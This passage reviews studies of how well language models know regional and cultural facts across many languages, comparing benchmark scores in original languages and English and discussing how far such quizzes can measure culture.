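Romanou and colleagues tested 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and four commercial models that have since had successors: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The instructions, which were in English in both settings, named the country of the exam, allowed the model to reason, and asked for the answer letter inside a tag. After seeing the models' replies, the team relaxed its scoring program to accept other clear forms, such as a bare letter.

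The table gives the in-language accuracy of ten of these models, averaged over languages so that each language counts equally. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
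| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% | 43.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% | 55.1% | 65.4% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 50.0% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 32.2% | 38.5% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 36.0% | 33.2% | 35.9% | 30.1% | 34.9% |

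Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, with an average drop of 14.5 points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight models. The averages are similar mainly because several open-weight models scored too close to chance to drop much. The four Tiny Aya models lost only 4 to 6 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost 23.0. After correction for guessing, Gemma 4 could answer about 73% of the anchored questions and 43% of the embedded ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the corrected figures are 82% and 67%.

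Too little training text about local matters would produce this pattern. Asking in English did not help, as the commercial models' average drop from anchored to embedded questions was even larger in translation, at 20.9 points. But how much we can infer about training data from the drop depends on which questions are labeled "embedded".

### How good the labels are

To check the labels, two AI researchers independently sorted 100 questions, 25 of each type, without seeing GPT-5.5's choices. According to the paper's appendix, they agreed with each other on 76.0% of the questions and with GPT-5.5 on 79.5% on average. Where the two researchers agreed, GPT-5.5 gave the same label 89.5% of the time. The main text gives 76.0% as the agreement between humans and GPT-5.5, but the appendix is more reliable because it describes the procedure in detail. GPT-5.5 was about as consistent with the researchers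 as they were with each other. But they worked from its English translations, so they could not notice translation errors. They also had no special way of knowing whether English sources cover, say, a Tyap harvest custom.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar model, GPT-5.2, more strictly in other languages. Three native speakers labelled each of 500 questions in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish. The model matched the majority on 90.6% of the questions when it only had to decide whether a question required cultural or regional knowledge. Its errors were usually questions that it labelled as requiring such knowledge and the native speakers did not. Agreement was lower with four finer classes, at 83.9% of the questions that had a clear majority, and the most common mistake was to label cultural knowledge as regional. The paper's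 classes differ from those of INCLUDE-2.0, and all five languages are European, but GPT-5.5 can probably separate algebra from local history fairly well, and anchored facts from embedded ones less well.

GPT-5.5 judged whether major English reference works reliably document the embedded facts, but nobody measured how scarce those facts are in English. Romanou and colleagues concede that the category is a matter of definition and that calibrating it would require an independent measure of availability. If GPT-5.5 never learned a fact, it may have judged the fact scarce for that reason, and "embedded" would then partly mean "unknown to GPT-5.5". In that case GPT-5.5 should have lost unusually many points on these questions. It lost 13.6, more than Gemini 3.5 Flash (11.2) but less than Claude Opus 4.7 (16.3) and GPT-5.4-mini (16.9). That is mildly reassuring, although models trained on much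 the same web text could share the same gaps.

### Original language or English

All four commercial models did better on region-specific questions (every type except region-agnostic) in the original language than in English, by 4.3 points (GPT-5.4-mini) to 9.7 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models, counting one Apertus model twice, did better in English, by as much as 11.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The two exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

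The results behind these averages varied between languages. For each pairing of a model and a language, Romanou and colleagues took the questions that the model got right in only one of the two versions, and tested whether the split was too uneven to be chance. For commercial models, it was too uneven in 210 of 355 pairings, and the model did better in the original language in 208 of those. For open-weight models, it was too uneven in 855 of 1,800 pairings, and the model did better in English in 674 of those and in the original language in 181.

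One explanation is that models find local facts more easily in the language of the place, if they read it well enough. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) provides earlier evidence for this. Native speakers wrote 500 questions about locally relevant topics in each of 31 languages, and people translated the non-English ones into English. Models had to write short answers instead of choosing from options. The three best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, scored 3 to 6 points higher in the original languages, while the weaker Mixtral 8x22B scored 2 points higher in English. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both.

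In INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-5.5 produced the English versions, and people did not check them in full. The region-agnostic scores suggest that something lowered the English results relative to the originals. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% on these questions in the original languages and 75.5% in English, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and 76.0%. There is no obvious reason why Gemini would be better at chemistry in Ewe or Sindhi than in English, so either translation made some questions harder or unanswerable, or the models' training data included some of the originals.

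Hupkes and Bogoychev directly measured how machine translation affects scores by comparing Google Translate's versions with human ones. All 11 models scored lower on the machine translations, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points on average. GPT-5.5 probably translates better than the sentence-by-sentence service they used, but it is likely to be weak in languages with little text. Some questions also don't work in translation. An English version of a question about Twi plurals, for example, may give away the answer or make no sense.

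GPT-5.5 also answered the questions in its own English wording, which may have helped it. It trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2 points in the original languages but scored 71.3% in English, against Gemini's 71.2%. A difference this small could also have other causes, such as Gemini's training data.

### Subtracting the language difficulty

To estimate how much of a model's loss in the original language comes from reading that language badly, Romanou and colleagues use a difference-in-differences, which means that they measure the same loss on two kinds of question and subtract one from the other. The main text describes the measure in more than one way, but the published figures follow the conditional definition in the appendix. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the calculation goes as follows:

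1. Take the region-specific questions that the model answered correctly in English. It got 32.7% of these wrong in the original language.
2. Take the region-agnostic questions that it answered correctly in English. It got 26.9% of these wrong in the original language.
3. Subtract the second share from the first, which leaves 5.8 points.

In symbols, Δ = P(wrong in original | right in English, region-specific) − P(wrong in original | right in English, region-agnostic). The region-agnostic term estimates how often the switch to the original language alone makes a model fail. A positive Δ would therefore mean that the model makes additional errors in the original language on regional facts it can produce in English.

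| Model | Region-specific answers lost | Region-agnostic answers lost | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32.7% | 26.9% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 54.2% | 3.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 39.9% | 40.3% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.5% | 18.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 10.5% | −1.2 |

Qwen 3 32B has the largest Δ of all the models, but its region-agnostic loss is still more than four-fifths of its region-specific loss. Taken at face value, this means its losses in the original languages mostly reflect general language ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash has no extra loss on regional questions. Δ is positive for 16 of the 20 open-weight models, but among the commercial models only for Claude Opus 4.7.

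Lucky guesses may account for much of the positive Δ. Qwen 3 32B scored 56.6% in English on region-specific questions and 71.6% on region-agnostic ones. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 26% of its correct answers in the first group and 13% in the second would be lucky. If it then guessed independently in the original language, it would miss three-quarters of those, or about 19% and 10% of its correct answers. Guessing alone could therefore produce a Δ of around 9 points, more than the 5.8 observed. This overstates the effect, since models tend to lean towards the same option in both languages, but it shows that harder questions raise Δ even when a model has no special trouble with regional facts. The same bias raises Gemini's Δ, which is still negative.

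Δ also leaves out questions that a model gets right only in the original language. A simpler measure, accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, counts them. Qwen 3 32B scored 7.3 points lower in the original language than in English on region-agnostic questions but only 3.0 points lower on region-specific ones, a difference of 4.3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language on region-agnostic questions and 9.7 points higher on region-specific ones, a difference of 4.1 points. All 23 models in the main results show a difference in the same direction, ranging from 3.0 to 8.3 points. By this measure, the original language helps more, or hurts less, on region-specific questions than on region-agnostic ones, even for models whose Δ suggests the opposite.

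Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found the same with a more careful version of this subtraction. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on local questions from INCLUDE and several national benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the questions into English, and native speakers removed those that were badly translated or not really local. To put easy and hard questions on one scale, the team used a statistical model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, θ is the language model's ability on that kind of question in that language, and σ turns any number into a probability.

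Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the models' ability in English from their ability in the local language. On general questions the difference was negative for every model and language in the main comparison, with a mean of −0.79, so the models did better in English. On local questions it was positive in some cases and negative in others. Subtracting the general difference from the local one gave a positive number in 98% of cases. The team concludes that models can often access local knowledge better through the local language, but that their weak command of the language hides this.

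Their design has a flaw that INCLUDE-2.0 avoids. The general questions, from Global MMLU, were translated from English, while the local questions were translated into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, the English versions of general questions and the local versions of local questions would both look easier, and the remainder would be positive even with no difference in knowledge. All INCLUDE-2.0 questions were originally written in the local language. The simple subtraction still comes out positive there, but translation may damage questions about local customs more than questions about algebra.

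Zhang and colleagues also assume that a question is equally difficult in every language, which looks doubtful for African languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual questions in English correlated only weakly with accuracy on the same questions in African languages, at 0.35 on one translated benchmark and 0.15 on another. It also reports that excluding replies a program could not read changed which prompt looked more accurate on the first benchmark, so format errors can also affect comparisons between languages.

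It seems unlikely, then, that models commonly know regional facts in English but have special difficulty recalling them in the local language. Weak open-weight models mostly lose points because they handle the language badly, and they lose them on chemistry questions as well as regional ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the training data also matters. The local-language advantage remaining after the subtraction was 1.44 in Chinese for models made in China and 0.74 for other models. Models from the United Arab Emirates and France also did better than others in their home languages. This is probably because developers train on more text from their own country, though each of these groups has only two to six models.

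None of these measures shows what a model would have known with more training text. Romanou and colleagues did not sort the languages of INCLUDE-2.0 into declared and undeclared ones for any model, a comparison the first INCLUDE also lacked for separate question types. The subtraction also does not detect facts that a model lacks in both languages.

### Questions that most models miss

Romanou and colleagues call those facts "knowledge-dark". A question is knowledge-dark if a pool of 23 models scores at or below chance on it both in the original language and in English. They count only anchored and embedded questions, because a wrong answer about a speed limit could mean that the model applied another country's law. By this definition, 13.6% of the questions are knowledge-dark. The share is 34.2% for Ghana (5,708 questions) and 30.0% for Nigeria (8,406 questions). It is higher for Qatar (37.5%)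 and Israel (36.8%), but these figures come from only 259 and 117 questions.

The pool appears to be the four commercial and 19 open-weight models of the main results. If all 23 guessed, about six would be right. A question would still count as dark if all four commercial models answered it correctly and the others all failed, since only 17% of the pool would be right. The label therefore reflects the performance of the whole pool, which can differ from that of the best models. Several models in the pool were barely better than guessing, including four versions of Tiny Aya, each with 3.35 billion weights. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 46.3% in Ga and 56.0% in Dagbani, both Ghanaian languages, so it clearly could answer some of the questions.

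A question can also be dark even if some models learned the fact. The pool scored significantly below chance on about half of the dark questions for Ghana and nearly all of those for Qatar. Models that guess should score around 25%, so a score well below that means that many of them chose the same wrong answer, perhaps because of a shared false belief, a tempting option or a mistake in the answer key. Models can also fail both versions of a question for unrelated reasons. For example, they may not be able to read the Tyap original, and GPT-5.5 may have misread it too and produced a faulty English version. This is most likely in languages with little text, which is where the dark share is high.

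The countries also contributed different kinds of exam. About 87% of the Ghanaian questions are region-anchored or region-embedded, compared with 7% of the Hungarian ones. The Ghanaian questions probably include many from exams in language, literature and customs, while the Hungarian ones must be mostly about law or general school subjects. The dark shares leave out law and general school subjects, but they still come from different exams, written to different standards.

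Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, did no better than guessing in two languages. It scored 23.3% on the 993 questions in Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia and Kenya, and 25.3% on the 273 questions in Tangale, a Nigerian language. The highest score in Oromo was 27.0%, from Gemma 3 4B, which is also close to chance. The highest in Tangale was 34.1%, from Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the test. Mistral's score is more likely due to a bias that happened to help, such as favoring one answer letter, than to better knowledge of Tangale.

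A chance-level score in Oromo could mean that the model can't read the language or that the questions are bad. Galician is a reason for caution, because it is closely related to Portuguese and Gemini 3.5 Flash surely reads it well. Yet the model scored only 31.7% on the 350 Galician questions, the highest score of any model. Hard exams, missing passages or a faulty answer key could explain that. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing languages or countries at all, since the exams differ from one another as much as they did in the first INCLUDE.

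The overall ranking of the models holds up fairly well within each language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the remaining 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

### Model size

Larger models usually know more, but they might still do relatively badly outside English. Romanou and colleagues tested this on region-agnostic questions, so that gaps in regional knowledge would not affect the results. They used only open-weight models because commercial developers do not publish the sizes of theirs. They fitted a regression that predicts whether a model answers a question correctly from the logarithm of the model's size, the language of the question, and the interaction of the two. The interaction shows whether the gap between English and the original language changes with model size. Other terms account for differences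 between model families, languages and questions.

Larger models answered more questions correctly (coefficient 0.430). At the average model size, the original language lowered the score (coefficient −0.371), which is roughly the difference between 60% in English and 51% in the original language. The interaction was 0.079, which would mean the gap narrows slightly as models grow, but its 95% interval runs from −0.214 to 0.447. The regression therefore doesn't settle whether the gap narrows with size. The gap could widen, or it could close completely in a model less than three times the average size (if the logarithms are natural).

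The published scores on region-agnostic questions give a clearer picture. The table shows how many points each model lost when it answered in the original language instead of English.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 9.6 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 16.3 | – | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 16.5 | – | 13.0 |
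| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 9.2 | – | 9.2 |

The gap narrowed in every family except Apertus, whose developers publish its training data. The regression may not have detected this because it also included very small models, some with fewer than a billion weights. A model that guesses in both languages has no gap, so the gap would first widen with size and then narrow, and a single interaction term cannot capture that. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in each of the four families they plotted, larger models did better on local questions in the local language relative to English, although the trend was nearly flat for Qwen 3.

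Even in the table, though, larger models still have a gap. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B model and still lost 10.1 points in the original languages.

### One language, many countries

The Spanish questions come from 16 countries and territories, so they can be used to test whether the effect of asking in Spanish varies by place. For each place with at least 30 region-specific questions, Romanou and colleagues calculated how many points the models gained from being asked in Spanish instead of English. They compared this gain with the average for all the places, which was only 0.2 points.

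The gain from Spanish was 2.3 points for Costa Rica, 1.4 for Cuba and 1.1 for Bolivia, each reliably above the average. Panama (−4.4) and Uruguay (−1.6) were reliably below it, and the models did better in English for both. Most of the other places, including Mexico, Argentina and Spain, did not differ reliably from the average. Panama's figure comes from only 40 questions, and the exams and their translations differ from country to country. The gains also don't measure how much the models know about each country, since a model could gain nothing from Spanish because it knows the facts equally well in both languages or because it knows them in neither.

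The contrast is larger in Chinese. Models scored 3.6 points higher in the original language on questions from mainland China but 1.2 points lower on those from Hong Kong. Some of the mainland questions probably come from public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in Chinese during training. In Arabic, the gain from using the original language ranged from 0.1 points for Egypt to −3.5 for the United Arab Emirates. The Portuguese questions from Brazil and Portugal showed no clear difference.

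Vocabulary is a more direct way to look for differences within a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on 934 items of regional vocabulary, such as *carro*, the preferred word for a car in many Latin American countries. The models' knowledge differed from country to country, with some patterns common to all the models and others specific to one model. The researchers also looked for a link between this knowledge and the amount of digital material available from each country, but the result depended on which of two question formats they used.

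## Everyday questions written by native speakers

Exams cover what a ministry or licensing office has put into a syllabus. They leave out much of the everyday knowledge that people share, such as when families eat dinner, what a guest brings to a wedding, or how a cook can tell that a local dish is done. People seldom write such things down, because everyone around them already knows. A model that learns from text could therefore do worse on everyday questions than on exams. It could also do better, since most adults find a question about dinner easier than one about tax law.

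The region-embedded questions of Romanou and colleagues come close to testing this kind of knowledge, but they are also exam questions. Several teams have instead asked native speakers to write new questions.

### Dinner times and school snacks

BLEnD (2024) is an early large test of this kind. Native speakers in 16 regions wrote questions about food, family, work, sport and holidays, such as what time people there usually have dinner. The organisers told them to avoid stereotypes and purely factual questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 language-region pairs for a contest. In each new region, five local people answered every question from their own experience, without a search engine or a language model. A system's short answer counts as correct only if it matches one of theirs exactly, apart from grammatical endings and accents.

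OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran for comparison, averaged 59.5% on the new regions, level with the top team. It scored higher in the local language than in English on questions about France (78.6% against 67.4%) and Japan (66.4% against 54.0%), but lower on Ireland (41.0% in Irish against 60.0% in English) and Morocco (31.2% in Arabic against 43.4% in English). INCLUDE-2.0 similarly found that asking exam questions in the local language helps models that handle the language well and hurts those that don't. Scoring by exact match may exaggerate the losses in languages where people spell the same answer in several ways.

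CulturalBench, published in 2025, uses multiple-choice questions that people wrote about their own cultures. According to Bagheri Nezhad, it exposes failures that standard multilingual tests rarely catch. Both tests cover far fewer languages than the exam benchmarks now do.

### How 350 researchers wrote Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers 141 language varieties, including dialects and, for some languages, separate versions in two scripts. It is named after PIQA, an English test from 2020 in which each question gives a practical goal and two possible methods, only one of which would work. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries, working in 146 groups, wrote the new questions in return for co-authorship.

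Each group had to supply at least 100 questions that an average native speaker could probably answer. The organisers encouraged questions about local food, objects, customs and folklore, and asked that the wrong answers not be absurd. The Finnish set covers saunas and log cabins, and the French set includes how to take the Paris metro. One group spent a month adapting sentences it had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. 128 groups drafted everything by hand. Another 16 had language models write first drafts and discarded most of them, and the two that kept count used 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts.

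This produced about 29,100 questions. The organisers chose 100 for each of 136 varieties, taking culture-specific ones first. They call the result the non-parallel split because the questions differ between languages. They count 59.9% of the split as culture-specific, meaning that the question concerns a tradition or saying, has an answer that would probably change from region to region, or contains a word with no good English equivalent. One organiser, a native English speaker, applied these rules to English machine translations, and redid the work for 18 languages where the translations turned out to be poor.

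Native speakers then checked nearly all the questions again and changed 7.3% of them. They replaced 22 Malayalam questions that made no sense. In small checks covering 12 varieties, people who had not seen the answers got 95.1% right on average, so most of the answer keys are probably correct.

The parallel split has the same questions in every language. Two English speakers wrote 109 questions about the properties of objects, space, time and counting, keeping local references to a minimum. Google's Gemini translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. In at least 25 varieties the verb for "melt" also means "dissolve", which made a question about sugar unusable. The organisers dropped six questions in total and kept 103, each with four answer options. The Ekpeye version has only 101 because the language, spoken in southern Nigeria, has no words for north,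 south, east and west.

### The gap between English and Ekpeye

The organisers tested 146 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these three, which date from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. On the parallel split, it answered every question correctly in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. The gap was 71 points for GPT-5.4 and 79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 99% in Finnish and 20% in Ekpeye. With about 100 four-option questions, 32% is within the range expected from guessing.

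Gemini answered every question correctly in English, and none of the questions depends on life in Nigeria, so its failure in Ekpeye is almost certainly a failure to read the language. Translation errors may have contributed, but native speakers had corrected the text. Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo needed the heaviest corrections, and Gemini scored badly in all three, so it apparently writes these languages about as poorly as it reads them. Scarce pre-training text is the obvious explanation, although the organisers did not measure how much text the models had seen.

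Such collapses are rare among the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro or another model scored at least 90% on the parallel split in 125 of the 131 varieties, including 93% in Yoruba, 95% in Igbo and 99% in Hausa. The best score was below 80% in four languages, all Nigerian: Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo.

Scores drop more for open-weight models, and in more regions. The best of those tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. It averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. Scores for open-weight models rose with size up to about 30 or 40 billion weights, then levelled off.

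### Comparing the two splits

Together, the two splits should help to separate language ability from local knowledge, with the culture-neutral questions as the control.

The raw scores are not comparable, though, because guessing yields 50% on the non-parallel split and 25% on the parallel one. For Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, the best scores are 92% on the parallel split and 72% on the non-parallel one. Correcting for guessing lowers them to 89% and 44%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 45. The table gives the best model scores for eight languages, with corrected figures in brackets.

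| Language | Culture-specific share of local questions | Parallel split | Non-parallel split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 100% (100%) | 96% (92%) |
| Yoruba | 100% | 93% (91%) | 90% (80%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 91% | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |
| Lingala | 53% | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Urhobo | 32% | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Isoko | 40% | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
| Idoma | 83% | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
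| Ekpeye | 67% | 32% (9%) | 70% (40%) |

*Global PIQA* gives the Ekpeye figure for the non-parallel split as 70% in one place and 65% in another, so it is uncertain. The paper interprets the drops in Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that the models know these cultures less well than they know the languages. That is plausible, and the drops are too large to be noise. With 100 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, or 18 after correction.

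The Nigerian languages at the bottom of the table show the opposite pattern. The local questions are probably easier, since a model that reads Isoko too poorly to reason about everyday objects is unlikely to know Isoko life almost perfectly. The organisers concede that many questions labelled culture-specific don't require the local knowledge they mention, because a reader can work out the answer from the rest of the text. They also took some parallel questions from ones that earlier frontier models had got wrong, which would make that split harder.

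The share of questions labeled culture-specific is a poor guide to difficulty. All 100 Odia questions are labeled culture-specific, and the best score is 99%. In Sundanese, a language of Indonesia, only 6% are, and the best score is 70%. With so few culture-specific questions, a lack of knowledge about Sundanese customs can hardly explain the low score. The models may process Sundanese poorly, or some of the questions may be faulty, but there are no scores on the same questions in another language to help distinguish these explanations.

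Comparing the two splits is therefore useful only within one language, after correcting for guessing, and when the difference is large. A better test would ask the same questions in both the original language and English, as INCLUDE-2.0 does. This already seems possible, because native speakers checked English translations of 92.6% of the local questions.

In all but a dozen varieties, the best score on the non-parallel split is 90% or more. In simplified Chinese it is 94%, and a native speaker scored 95%. Two-option questions probably make it too easy to guess well, and a lot of everyday knowledge is probably also written down somewhere. For instance, 29 of the groups drew on recipe blogs, question forums and similar sources, which models may also have trained on.

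### Short answers about local topics

For the short-answer questions in MultiLoKo, Hupkes and Bogoychev picked passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages for each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language area, like a singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, like YouTube), and the team discarded anything above 3. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions about the remaining topics, each with a single correct answer. The team kept a question only if two other people arrived at the same answer.

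MultiLoKo's questions therefore concern facts that someone has already written down, often in the local language. It tests unwritten everyday knowledge less well than Global PIQA does, but it is harder overall. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, with a gap of 34.8 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o averaged 34.0%, with a gap of 48.8 points.

Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages, and compared each model's score on these with its score on the local questions. Averaged across languages, the two scores were nearly the same, and the models ranked in the same order. In single languages, though, the two scores differed by up to 21 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22 for GPT-4o. A developer who relied on translated questions could therefore pick a reasonable model but try to improve it in the wrong languages.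 The paper defines the sign of the difference in two contradictory ways, so it is unclear which languages score higher on the translated questions.

Asking the local questions in English helps explain some of the low scores. Bengali ranked 26th among the languages by average score when the questions were in Bengali, but 4th when the same questions were in English, so the models evidently knew many of the facts but read Bengali poorly. Russian fell from 7th to 21st when its questions were asked in English. Most languages changed rank only slightly, which Hupkes and Bogoychev take to mean that the difficulty of the questions matters a good deal. They suspect that Tagalog had the second-highest average because its writers asked easier questions.

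Hupkes and Bogoychev also warn that the scores alone don't show which model transfers knowledge best between languages, because a model may do equally well in two languages if the fact appeared in the training text for both. Their strict marking has drawbacks too. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 34.3% to 27.7% after post-training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the program could not extract its answers. They left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their comparisons between languages.

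Newer results cover only the questions originally written in English. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports scores of 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro for transfer from these questions to their translations. Asking the question in several languages at once usually raised the scores by a few points. These scores aren't comparable with the 34.4%, and because the questions were written for English speakers, the scores don't measure what newer models know about Bengal or Sweden.

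*MSQA* (2026), another short-answer test with locally sourced questions, sorts wrong answers by type. Of these, 47.3% misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, 21.1% confused historical events or dates, and 19.0% misunderstood local terms. The order was the same for every model. The percentages partly depend on the questions' topics, but the models were rarely wrong just because they gave no usable answer.

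### Answers marked by experts' criteria

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions for India, which the company calls ChatGPT's second-largest market. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. They cover ten areas, from food and religion to law and architecture. The writers were 261 Indian experts, including a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a scholar of temples in Odisha.

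The model writes a full answer. The expert who wrote the question also lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each criterion. A second model checks the answer against this list, and the score is the share of points the answer earns. A partly correct explanation therefore gets partial credit, unlike in a multiple-choice test. The accuracy of the marking depends on how well the second model reads Odia or Kannada.

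The news site Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40%. OpenAI had tried every draft question on its strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of them failed. The score therefore doesn't show how much of what Indians know about India GPT-5 also knew. If the experts had written 1,000 questions and the models could answer 700 of them well, the filter would have removed nearly all of the 700, and the models would have scored badly on the rest.

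OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors' models. It also warns against ranking the languages, because each has different questions. It intends to use IndQA to track one family of models over time.

Two smaller tests in Nigerian languages got different results when models switched from English to the local language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) scored multiple-choice answers and had people rate written ones. Most models' answers were already inaccurate and thin in English, and switching to Igbo did not make them significantly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved. *AfriNORM* (2026) tested knowledge of Yoruba social norms and found that models did worse in Yoruba. GPT-5 fell from 98.5% in English to 89.2% in Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.9% to 52.3%.

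The first result seems to come from missing facts, and the second from trouble with reading or recall. The different formats may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can recognise a norm that it could not describe well. The Yoruba test is also small. Its percentages fit a set of about 65 questions, in which case GPT-5's drop is a difference of six answers.

### Whether a quiz can measure culture

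*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) objects to the whole approach. Drawing on sociocultural linguistics, it argues that culture is something people do together and keep changing, and that a list of facts cannot capture it. Most text about customs explains them to others by describing the typical case, so a model trained on it learns the stereotype. The model may know that guests in some country take off their shoes, without knowing who ignores the rule or what it means when someone does.

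*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks and found recurring faults, including treating a country as one culture and overlooking differences within it. BLEnD's multiple-choice version is open to this criticism because it counts the most common local answer as the correct one, so someone whose family eats dinner two hours later than their neighbours would be marked wrong for answering from their own experience.

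The choice of facts can be narrow too. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found 128 questions about Colombia in SimpleQA, an English test of short factual questions. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and they trace back to a single contributor. Better editing could fix this careless selection, but the argument about stereotypes would still apply to a perfectly balanced quiz.

Models can also know a cultural fact but fail to use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) placed hints about a user's background in conversations, and reports that models recognised the background but did not adapt their answers to it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. When the prompt stated a false norm, answers that fit the real one fell by 32 to 47 points, even where the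 model had answered correctly from the country's name alone. A model that scores well on a cultural quiz may therefore still give poor advice about how to behave.

A model can also pass a cultural test by relying on surface cues, such as names and wording. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write stories and news items about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. Software extracted the cultural details and rated how relevant each was to the three cultures. The details were always most relevant to the culture of the language used. The study then trained a classifier to tell which language a detail came from. Its accuracy dropped substantially once all the details were in English, and replacing the names with a neutral token reduced it further, so much of the apparent cultural content was vocabulary and names.

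The experiment used stories, so it doesn't show how many quiz questions models can answer from names alone. But models can use the same shortcut on quizzes, which probably explains how the English-only model of Oji and colleagues beat chance on Persian questions. Names can also mislead. Pawar, Arora and colleagues found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that models make strong assumptions about users' culture from their names. Such assumptions would help on a quiz but would annoy many real users.

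Test builders accept much of this criticism. Global PIQA describes its questions as snapshots from particular researchers rather than portraits of whole cultures, and admits that stereotypes may remain. It responds mainly by pointing to its method, in which native speakers decided what was worth asking and the organisers accepted a group's judgement when it marked a question as culture-specific. It also cites a finding that scores on locally made tests agree better with people's opinions of a model than scores on translated tests do. If that holds up, these tests are useful even though they leave out most of what anthropologists mean by culture.

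Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to score BLEnD answers by similarity of meaning because a croissant and a slice of cake are similar, but only one may be what people in a given place eat for breakfast. BLEnD also accepts several answers to a question and lets respondents say that the question does not apply to them. Other teams have changed the task. For example, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) collects riddles from communities so that a model has to reason with local knowledge as well as recall it.

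The objection matters less if we only want to know what models learned in pre-training. Whatever else culture involves, a model that has never learned what a dish contains can't discuss it sensibly, and a quiz can detect that gap. Surface cues are a more serious problem because they can let a model choose the right option without knowing the fact. Short-answer questions reduce this risk because they offer no options to match against, though a name in the question can still help a model guess.

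## What training corpora contain and what models recall from them

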